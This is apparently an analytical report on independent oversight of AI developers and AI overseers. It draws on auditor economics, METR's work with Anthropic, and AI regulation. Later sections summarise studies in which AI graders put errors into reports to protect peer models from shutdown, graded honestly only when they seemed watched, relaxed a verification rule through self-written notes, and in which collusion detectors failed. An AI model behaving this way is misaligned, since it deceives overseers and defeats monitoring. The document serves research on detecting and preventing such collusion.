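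The bonus started a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations as the bonus began, which suggests that auditors became more candid. However, the researchers introduced the bonus by showing auditors how the formula scored their first-year work. Some of the jump may have come from auditors learning that they were being scored, and no group of auditors received the scores without the money.

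Some audit firms in the experiment worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system. Because the firms had the same skill under both systems, better auditors signing up for the new one can't explain the difference. A change in the firms' incentives was enough to change what they reported.

This is encouraging for anyone who oversees AI developers, but Gujarat had hundreds of plants and 34 to 42 audit firms working in the study, whereas there are only a few leading AI developers and not many organisations able to audit them. If one of three candidates is much better than the others, choosing by lot could lose more in skill than it gains in honesty.

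The other difference is that a second team can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but would find it much harder to repeat an AI auditor's final judgement that a risk is low. Two honest teams might disagree about it. A principal could still back-check part of an AI audit, such as the scores on a set of tests or the labels on a sample of logs. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies don't make standardised claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute. On this view, companies urgently need to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop such methods.

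### Whether developers should choose their auditors

In most outside assessments of AI systems, the developer picks the assessor, as in the old Gujarat arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, argued for this in August 2025. There are real reasons for it, since a developer knows which expertise its staff lack and has to manage the security risk from every outsider who handles an unreleased model. But the forum isn't a neutral judge, because its members would do the choosing.

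A related argument is that the most independent auditors may be less efficient. An auditor that has never worked with a developer has to learn how its systems fit together before it can find much. Suppose an audit lasts 12 weeks a year, and a new auditor spends 5 of them learning while a returning one spends 1. Over three years, a principal gets 21 weeks of useful work by appointing a new auditor each year and 29 by keeping the same one. If auditors find faults at a steady rate during those useful weeks, the auditor that stays reveals more as long as it withholds less than about 28% of what it finds.

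The argument has some force, but it supports long appointments more than letting the developer choose. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business is costly, as in financial auditing. A principal could appoint an auditor for three years, guarantee its fee and rule out renewal. The auditor would then have time to learn the business and no reappointment to seek. A time limit isn't enough on its own. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, which achieved little while auditors could win other clients with a reputation for leniency.

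### Safeguards and levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal for AI is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). It calls for outside experts to check developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. The checks would cover the whole company, including models used only internally and how managers make safety decisions.

Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and people moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several organisations could share an audit when no single one has all the expertise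 needed. A new body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies.

The proposal is weaker than the Gujarat reform on the main issue there, which was who chooses and pays the auditor. Standard terms make it harder for a company to shop around, but the company still chooses its auditor, and the proposal leaves the method of payment for further study. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or could sell services related to audits. They know the subject well because of this work, but their employers could gain from a rule that made audits normal.

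The proposal also sorts audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information from the company, often about one system | The best existing practice, proposed as the minimum for advanced AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, fewer company statements taken on trust, and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
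| 3 | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels are useful because a reader of an audit report otherwise can't tell a thorough investigation from a short visit. They also show how much current audits depend on the developer's honesty. At the first two levels, the only feasible ones, an auditor can't rule out that the company has deceived it about something important.

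### METR's access to Anthropic

In 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR assessed how well the model could carry out AI research. METR (2026) says it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR could also test the model itself for ten business days. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. The assessment seems close to the first assurance level.

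In October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company gave six METR employees equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead. It also says they need to be independent, holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

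METR is more financially independent than a commercial auditor would be. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. Operational independence is harder. METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The cost of its Hugging Face investigation shows that the tokens are a considerable benefit. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR's other work would become harder too.

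METR had already begun a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), when Anthropic announced the employee-like access. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR studied internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up came from AI. No outsider could have made this estimate from public information.

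Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to publish its main conclusions about risk freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

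These terms prevented Anthropic from turning a bad verdict into a good one by cutting the text, but they didn't let anyone else check the verdict. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. A second team might well read the same data differently, but the redactions prevent one from trying. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would be dangerous to spread. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and readers can't tell which motive Anthropic had.

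One remedy would be to give the full text to someone other than the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report while sharing the complete one with the company's board and executives and, in some cases, a regulator. A regulator could also let a second auditor repeat parts of the analysis under the same confidentiality rules.

METR has criticised Anthropic despite depending on it. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, it found that a staff survey in the report had too small a sample and questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models had been low, but considered it plausible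 that those models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Anthropic widened METR's access after the first of these criticisms, which is some evidence that harsh findings don't automatically end the relationship, though only from one company in one year. Neither review called for anything as costly as withdrawing a model. Anthropic may even have partly welcomed the finding about faster progress, because it was about to sell shares to the public and investors might like to hear that its models were improving quickly.

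Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the comparison fails on this last point because a bank can't remove its supervisors.

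Gyges goes further, suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR's published criticisms make that hard to accept, but they don't resolve the concern about revocable access. The table compares METR's position with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lot | Anthropic |
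| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors, with tokens from AI companies |
| Can the audited party end the arrangement? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does anyone repeat the work? | No | Yes, for 20% of readings | No |

METR resembles the reformed auditors only in how it is paid. Its independence otherwise depends on its reputation and on the embarrassment Anthropic would suffer by ending the arrangement. That may be enough while the public is watching. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is talking to others. Adding evaluators could create more chances to find a fault, but would also make it easier for the company to drop any one of them.

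### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor inside a company depends on employees who are willing to talk to it. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports the two sides' conflicting accounts of why.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what the three had done.

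Korbak reported being told that the dismissal was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

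The public record doesn't show which account is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee can break a rule on sensitive information while trying to give an auditor what it needs. The researchers feared that their colleagues might now be less open about safety, and that risk exists whichever account is correct. Employees who don't know exactly what they may tell an auditor will tend to say less, and the auditor can't easily notice what they have left out.

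A developer and its auditor could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, which employees may speak freely and what they may share. The auditor could also have the right to learn of any disciplinary case involving an employee's contact with it. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditing, but a rule that covered only the auditors would leave their sources inside the company unprotected.

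### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the most explicit standards, although they apply mainly to products it classes as high-risk, such as some biometric systems. When such a system needs an outside assessment, the assessor must have competent staff and be independent of the provider and its competitors. But the provider may choose among the approved assessors and pays the one it picks, an arrangement that rewarded leniency in the old Gujarat system.

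The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but doesn't require them to hire an auditor. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they search for suitable evaluators and can't find any. The second exception accounts for the shortage of skilled evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help end that shortage.

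The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can draw them from a scientific panel whose members must be experts in AI and independent of AI providers. This power comes closest to the new system in Gujarat because the principal chooses the overseer.

American states have relied more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators were involved before a release. The act sets no standard for those evaluators' competence or independence, so a weak assessment by a friendly firm would count as involvement. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relies on incident reports and published safety plans.

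The main federal commitment so far is voluntary. Anthropic describes a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In December 2026, the news site Transformer reported on a discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would go much further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies.

Government evaluators would work for the state rather than METR, and a developer couldn't dismiss them for an unwelcome report. If they had a legal right of access, they would also be more like the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison. Their weakness is likely to be skill. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments to have the expertise, staff and speed the work demands. A government could hire people from the AI companies, but cooling-off periods to protect their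 independence would make the jobs harder to fill.

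## Preventing collusion between overseer and overseen

A carefully chosen overseer can still stop serving the principal later. The overseer and the overseen party usually deal with each other more than either deals with the principal, and both may come to benefit when a fault stays hidden. Economists have analyzed such deals in factories and government contracts, where the guilty party has to offer the overseer something for its silence. AI models may collude without payment, so only part of that analysis applies to them.

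### What silence is worth

Tirole set out the basic model in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; final version 1986). A worker (the agent) makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer (the supervisor) inspects a sample and reports the number of faults to the principal, who sees only that parts have arrived. If the worker and the engineer can't make private deals, the principal can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the principal can cut the worker's pay when the report is bad.

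Private deals between the engineer and the worker ruin this arrangement. The engineer gains nothing by reporting a fault and the worker loses by it, so the worker can keep the engineer quiet with a small favour. The principal could reward the engineer for reporting. But if favours lose no value when they are passed on, the reward has to match the worker's whole loss. In this extreme case the engineer is useless, because the principal pays out everything it saves on the worker's wages. The engineer is of some use again if the principal eventually sees something that depends on quality and can tie the engineer's pay to it.

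Tirole notes that the favours an overseer receives for colluding are seldom money. Workers can reward a lenient foreman by keeping the workshop free of trouble. A defence contractor can hire the official who once supervised it. The principal may see the hiring but can't prove it was a reward, since the contractor can say it hired the official for their talent.

Favours also tend to lose value on the way, because the two sides have to disguise them and can't take a broken promise to court. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) credits Tirole with a later model that takes this loss as given, and derives it from the supervisor's dislike of risk. Let S be what exposure would cost the overseen party, λ the share of a side deal lost in making it, p the chance of an independent audit, and F the overseer's penalty if that audit finds a concealed fault. Silence doesn't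 pay as long as the overseer's reward for reporting, R, satisfies

R ≥ (1 − λ) × S − p × F.

Suppose exposure would cost a developer 100 and half of any side payment is lost before it reaches the overseer. The developer will pay up to 100 for silence, of which the overseer receives 50, so the reward for reporting, R, must be at least 50. If an independent auditor checks one case in ten and the overseer's penalty is 200, the overseer expects to lose 20 by staying silent, and the required reward falls to 30. If the audit also exposes the developer, silence is worth only 90 to the developer, and the required reward falls to 25. Penalising the developer instead of the overseer is half as effective, because an expected penalty of 20 reduces the developer's offer by 20 but reduces what the overseer receives by only 10.

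Punishing a guilty developer more harshly can make collusion more expensive to prevent. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) shows why, using a model in which shareholders rely on auditors to report on a manager. The manager will offer a larger bribe to avoid a harsher punishment. The paper also compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but can be bribed, with external auditors, who are expensive but honest. The best contract may use the internal auditor and send in the external one at random. The table applies both ideas to the example.

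| Arrangement | Smallest reward that keeps the overseer honest |
|---|---|
| Exposure costs the developer 100, no audits | 50 |
| Same, with one case in ten audited | 30 |
| Exposure costs the developer 300, one case in ten audited | 130 |
| Exposure costs the developer 100, one case in four audited | 0 |

The reward would be 10 at the Gujarat back-check rate of one in five. Frequent audits have another advantage over large rewards, because a reward for reporting faults also pays for invented ones. A principal who offers such a reward has to insist on evidence that someone else can check.

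### When some collusion is worth tolerating

Preventing all collusion can cost more than it saves. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarree (1996) assume that only some auditors are honest and that the principal can't tell which. To deter the dishonest ones, the principal has to reward every auditor who reports a fault, including those who would have reported it anyway.

For example, suppose one auditor in ten would take the bribe and the reward for refusing it is 50. Paying the reward adds 50 to the cost of each faulty system and exposes one extra fault in ten. Each extra fault found therefore costs 500, and a principal who loses less than that from a hidden fault should not pay the reward. Kofman and Lawarree prove that tolerating collusion is always best once the punishment is high enough. This is probably because a severe punishment makes bribes very expensive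 to prevent, while the risk of meeting an honest auditor already deters most managers.

I would apply this result to AI overseers only for minor faults, because some faults in a powerful model could cause losses far larger than any reward. The calculation also assumes a new auditor for each case. If a developer uses one AI grader for everything, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the grader is dishonest, then there is a one-in-ten chance that it hides every fault of the relevant kind.

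Collusion can also start before the overseer has found a fault. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006), the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. An overseer that finds no faults doesn't have to lie about them, so a principal should record what the overseer examined as well as what it concluded.

### Collusion without a bribe

Training can make an overseer stay silent about faults, just as a bribe can. If training has taught a grader to pass a certain kind of work and has taught the overseen system to produce it, the faults in that work stay hidden even though neither model has offered the other anything. There is no bribe for the principal to outbid, but it can retrain the grader or use a different one.

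To collude, two models would have to settle on the same plan. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this without messages, using games that two players win only if they make the same choice, such as the same number between 1 and 100. People manage by picking an option that stands out. The more than 20 models tested often matched or beat people, though they did worse where the obvious choice depended on culture, and longer reasoning didn't help. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups, because their answers varied less.

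Jointly hiding a fault is much harder than matching a choice in a game, because it also requires a shared aim. But the result shows that keeping models apart doesn't guarantee they can't coordinate. Copies of one model don't need to agree on a signal if both would choose the same one anyway.

The models' written reasoning may not reveal collusion either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes pricing games in which DeepSeek-R1 agents set prices for competing firms. The agents tended to keep prices above the competitive level even when instructed not to collude. The researchers could also steer them towards extreme collusion or fierce competition without another language model being able to tell from their reasoning. These agents were sellers that profited from each other's restraint, and none oversaw another, so the experiment is better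 evidence of the limits of reading a model's reasoning than of how often graders collude.

### Reviewers that stop checking

Experiments closer to oversight use a game by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents review each other's work over ten rounds. An agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how the partner did it. The logs run to thousands of characters, but the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so under the rules they must always reject. But after each round the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the quality of the work, and they score 10 points for each match. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of agents began accepting each other's unverified work in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

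The scoring rewarded agents for accepting their partner's work blindly, so they didn't need an agreement to do it. The work was right about 87% of the time, so blind acceptance earned 8.7 points on average, compared with 1.3 for obeying the rule. Agents wrote themselves notes relaxing the rule and then followed the notes.

An obvious fix is to add a penalty for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues show that the penalty has to grow with the partner's skill. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, with a further loss of λ for accepting wrong work. If the partner is right with probability p, blind acceptance still pays unless λ is above

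(4p − 2) / (1 − p).

That is about 11 when the partner is right 87% of the time and 36 at 95%, so the temptation to stop checking the overseen system grows as the system improves.

Luo and colleagues instead trained a model with rewards that depended on whether it had seen the full log. Without the log, the model always lost a point for accepting and got nothing for rejecting. With the log, it gained a point for a correct verdict. On ten new task sequences, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted unverified work fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable drop in how well they did their own tasks. The trained model also accepted work as readily as before when it had the log. The method requires an easy way to confirm that an overseer has seen the evidence. In this case, a program could do that by comparing text.

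*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examines what ends the habit once it has formed. Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents at the point where both had accepted unverified work twice, then resumed each history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting unverified work in the next four or five rounds.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
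|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents' memory wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both agents' memory wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

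Neither removing the incentive after collusion had started nor the penalty alone did much to stop it. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion completely only when the reward had also stopped. When the reward continued, DeepSeek agents with wiped memories began colluding again within a few rounds.

In the most informative test, Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The other agent had just accepted its partner's unverified work, but it wrongly accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. So these agents had learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, rather than to protect each other. They had learned this under a rule they couldn't follow and a score that penalized them for trying. "Collusion" is too strong a word for that, but the principal loses in much the same way, since the 13% of work that is wrong is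 accepted along with the rest.

### Graders that shield other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested whether models would protect one another from a bad verdict. A critic model graded another model's work, knowing that a low grade would lead to the other model's shutdown. The work was deliberately poor, so an honest critic had to fail it. The critic wasn't asked to protect the other model, and only learned from a file or a memory summary how well the two had worked together before. All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected the other model, for instance by putting errors into their reports. They did so more for partners that had been cooperative. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some critics graded accurately when they appeared to think people were watching and fudged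 the scores when they didn't.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* replicated the main tests on five of the models. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, but its size sometimes differed. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across the four models in that test, the critics protected the human about as much as the AI.

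Given that comparison, a principal should hide the consequences of the verdict from the grader rather than choose a grader from elsewhere, because the leniency extends to anyone who would suffer from the verdict, not just other AI models. A grader doesn't need to know what a failing score will lead to, or whether it has worked with the author before. Withholding these facts takes almost no effort, though none of these studies tested how much it would help. Some Claude models refused to grade at all, which is inconvenient but much better for the principal than a false score.

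### Detecting collusion inside the models

Since a colluding pair may write nothing suspicious, some researchers look at the models' internal activity instead. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduced a set of tests called NARCBench. The paper's detector scores how closely each agent's internal activity resembles that of known colluders, combines the scores across the group, and flags the group if the combined score exceeds a threshold. It separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly.

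Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a flaw in that result. Every colluder in the tests had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a detector could succeed by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction but refused. They measured the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluder above a randomly chosen innocent agent (0.5 is guessing). The published NARCBench detector scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. A rival detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. A new detector trained on refusers reached 1.00, but fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model was reading.

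Timing had also inflated the earlier results. The agents in these tests discuss a decision and then vote. A simple rule that looks only at who voted for the colluders' option reaches 0.99 after the vote but finds nothing before it. Reading the discussion doesn't help much either, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued openly for the option they wanted.

The agents' internal activity does contain some trace of the decision itself to collude. When Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to collude, a detector trained on those choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. At a threshold that gave one false alarm per hundred innocent discussions, it caught 45% of attempts to collude. If one discussion in a thousand were collusive, the detector would raise more than 20 false alarms for every true one.

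The most relevant test for overseers is the one in which the researchers trained the collusive goal into the models and gave no instruction to collude. Detectors identified those agents with an AUROC of 0.995. This is encouraging because an AI grader that shares the overseen system's disposition could collude without being instructed to. But the detectors may have responded to other traces of the deliberate training. They also need access to the grader's internals, which a developer doesn't have for a competitor's model.

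### Weighing the remedies

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) collect the methods regulators use against cartels and corrupt officials and ask how each might work on AI agents. The experiments provide evidence for judging several of these methods.

Choosing an overseer of different origin helps prevent collusion that comes from shared training or similar reasoning, but does little against habits the models acquire while working. When Cahyono replaced one colluding agent with a model from another company without changing the reward, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. How quickly it returned depended on the replacement model, so a principal could test how quickly candidates start colluding.

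Cutting the channel between overseer and overseen is harder than it sounds. Deleting the record of past conversations after the reward had stopped ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% for Gemini and left it at 100% for DeepSeek. The narrow channel had also made honest checking impossible. In a better, one-way arrangement, the overseer receives the complete record of the work directly from the system's logs, and the overseen system can't add messages or see the overseer's reasons.

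Earlier work supports rotating overseers. Tirole argues that the longer two parties deal with each other, the more easily they can keep an unspoken bargain. This counts against long appointments, even though they let an auditor learn a developer's business. Idowu and colleagues add that supervisors who stay too long may adopt an industry's outlook without noticing. Starting a new session of an AI model clears its memory but does not change its trained dispositions. Rotating between different models addresses both, provided that no memory passes between them.

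Competition authorities get many of their best cartel cases by rewarding the first member to confess. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest similarly rewarding AI agents that report their partners, and adding agents whose only job is to expose collusion. Such rewards affect a model most during training, and the same seems true of penalties. Idowu and colleagues describe simulated pricing agents whose collusion almost vanished when a large penalty entered their learning rule, whereas Cahyono's models mostly did not respond to a penalty that appeared in their scores. The main danger is false accusation, since critics trained to win debates learned to invent faults. A principal should therefore reward only reports that an independent check confirms.

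Random outside checks are the most dependable remedy because they can catch a missed fault whether the cause was a bribe, a trained disposition or a mistake that both models share. They are less likely to expose an overseer that hides only a few faults. If an outside reviewer rechecks a random tenth of the cases an overseer passed and never misses a fault, an overseer that hid 20 faults has an 88% chance of being caught, but one that hid three has only a 27% chance. A principal should therefore recheck every passed case in which a missed fault would be serious, and sample the rest. When the overseer gives its verdict, it shouldn't be able to tell which cases will be rechecked, because some critics graded honestly only when they seemed to think someone was watching.

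## Rewarding overseers for accuracy

A principal can use random checks to reward accurate overseers as well as to expose bad ones. If an overseer's reward depends on how well its verdicts match the checks, a skilled candidate with a conflict of interest has a reason to report accurately, and the principal may not have to choose a less skilled one instead. How well this works depends mainly on how often the principal can find out the truth.

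### Paying for accuracy when some answers are known

An overseer can state how likely a piece of work is to be faulty instead of passing or failing it. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which an overseer maximises its expected pay by stating the probability it actually believes. Some natural-looking formulas don't have this property. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 70% chance that the work is faulty, and earns $10 times the probability it gave to whatever turns out to be true. Reporting 70% earns 0.7 × $7 + 0.3 × $3, or $5.80, on average. Reporting 100% earns $7 on average, so the formula rewards exaggeration.

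The quadratic rule is proper. The overseer reports a probability r and loses a share of a $10 stake equal to (r − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the work is faulty and 0 if it is sound. Reporting 70% now earns $7.90 on average, while reporting 50% earns $7.50 and reporting 100% earns $7. If the overseer's true belief is p, the share of the stake it expects to lose is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when r equals p. The second is the penalty for being unsure, which the overseer can reduce only by investigating. The rule therefore rewards effort as well as honesty.

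The principal can apply the rule only to cases where it learns the truth, which limits how much effort the rule can pay for. Suppose an overseer knows only that 20% of the work is faulty. Without investigating, it does best to report 20% every time, which loses 16% of the stake on average. A perfect investigation would save that 16%, but only if the principal checks the case. The table shows the most an investigation can cost and still be worthwhile for the overseer when the stake is $100.

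| Share of cases checked | 20% of work is faulty | 1% of work is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $16.00 | $0.99 |
| 20% | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| 10% | $1.60 | $0.10 |
| 1% | $0.16 | $0.01 |

A principal who checks one case in a hundred could restore the top row by raising the stake to $10,000. The average bill would stay the same, because the principal would pay only on checked cases. But the overseer's income would depend heavily on which cases happened to be checked, and few people or firms would accept that risk. For an AI overseer, the score serves as a training reward, so rare checks leave the model few scored cases to learn from.

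By the same arithmetic, the rule can overcome only a limited amount of bias. With a $100 stake and checks on 10% of cases, an overseer that is certain of a fault but reports a probability of zero loses $10 on average. Anyone who can offer it more than $10 to hide the fault can still make a side deal.

The cases the principal checks also have to resemble the ones it doesn't. In Gujarat, the colleges could repeat any chimney reading, so the accuracy bonus covered the auditors' ordinary work. A principal who knows the answers only to easy questions can reward accuracy only on those. If the overseer can recognise the easy questions, it has no reason to take care over the others.

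### When good work makes auditing unprofitable

As the last column of the table shows, looking for faults earns an overseer less reward once the overseen system has improved and faults are rare. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, using a game between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which can have any answer checked. The solver gets an extra gain from giving a bad answer, perhaps because earlier training rewarded it for sounding plausible, but loses more than that gain if an audit catches the bad answer. The auditor is rewarded for each bad answer it catches, penalized for each audit, and penalized further if the audited answer turns out to be good.

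Neither side can stick to one course. If the auditor checked everything, the solver would always answer well, and the auditor would then lose by checking. If the auditor checked nothing, the solver would always take the extra gain. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, is one in which both sides mix their actions:

share of good answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm penalty)

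share of answers audited = solver's gain from a bad answer / solver's loss when caught.

With a catch reward of 10, an audit cost of 1 and a false-alarm penalty of 5, 60% of the answers are good. An audit then earns an average of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 0, so the auditor has no reason to audit more or less. The table changes one number at a time from this baseline, which also includes a gain of 2 from a bad answer and a loss of 8 when caught.

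| Change | Good answers | Answers audited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 25% |
| Solver's loss when caught doubled to 16 | 60% | 12.5% |
| Solver's gain from a bad answer doubled to 4 | 60% | 50% |
| Catch reward doubled to 20 | 76% | 25% |
| False-alarm penalty cut to 1 | 82% | 25% |

Doubling the solver's loss halves the auditing and leaves the quality of the answers unchanged. The solver answers better at first, but the auditor then loses more than it gains by auditing. It audits less, and bad answers return until its gains and losses balance again. To get lastingly better answers, the principal has to change the auditor's rewards, which can lead to more wasted audits. For example, cutting the false-alarm penalty raises the number of good answers audited unnecessarily from 15 in every hundred answers to about 20.

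Models in training may never settle at this equilibrium. If the solver reaches 70% good answers, each audit lowers the auditor's reward by 1.5 on average, so training makes the auditor audit less. Once it audits fewer than 25% of the answers, bad answers earn the solver more reward than good ones, and the solver gets worse. When only 50% of its answers are good, each audit raises the auditor's reward by 1.5 on average, and the auditor audits more again. The two models can keep circling the equilibrium, and a developer who stops training at the wrong moment may end up with an auditor that audits almost nothing.

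The principal would most like good answers that need no auditing, but no fixed rewards make this an equilibrium as long as the solver is tempted to give bad answers. Models in training change gradually, though, so a principal may be able to hold them near this point by adjusting the rewards during training. Agarwal and colleagues built a controller that chooses among eight sets of rewards. After each round of training, it measures the results on separate problems. A correct answer that the auditor leaves alone counts as 1, a caught error as 0.5, an abstention as 0.1, a false alarm as −0.3 and a missed error as −1. The controller then favours the sets that have recently done well, while still trying those it has little information about.

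They tested this on programming problems, using copies of a small Qwen model as solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor could respond with a test that it expected the program to fail. Before training, the solver submitted a wrong program on 61.9% of attempts at problems not used in training. Training with adaptive rewards cut this to 28.6%. The rate was 59.8% and 60.8% after training with two versions of fixed rewards, and 62.2% after training without an auditor. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 56.8% with adaptive rewards and 84% with one of the fixed-reward versions.

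One of the fixed versions failed as the theory predicts. As the solver improved, the auditor had too little to gain from checking, and about halfway through training it declined to flag 99.7% of the time.

Much of the improvement came from the solver learning when not to answer. When the researchers forced it to attempt problems it would have skipped, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all problems, so it was skipping roughly the right ones. However, it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems overall than the solver trained with simple right-or-wrong rewards.

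The evidence that the auditor became a better overseer is weaker. When Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training, later solvers generally did better whichever auditor they had. The auditors' average contribution peaked about a quarter of the way through training, then levelled off or fell slightly. Agarwal and colleagues also trained each version only once.

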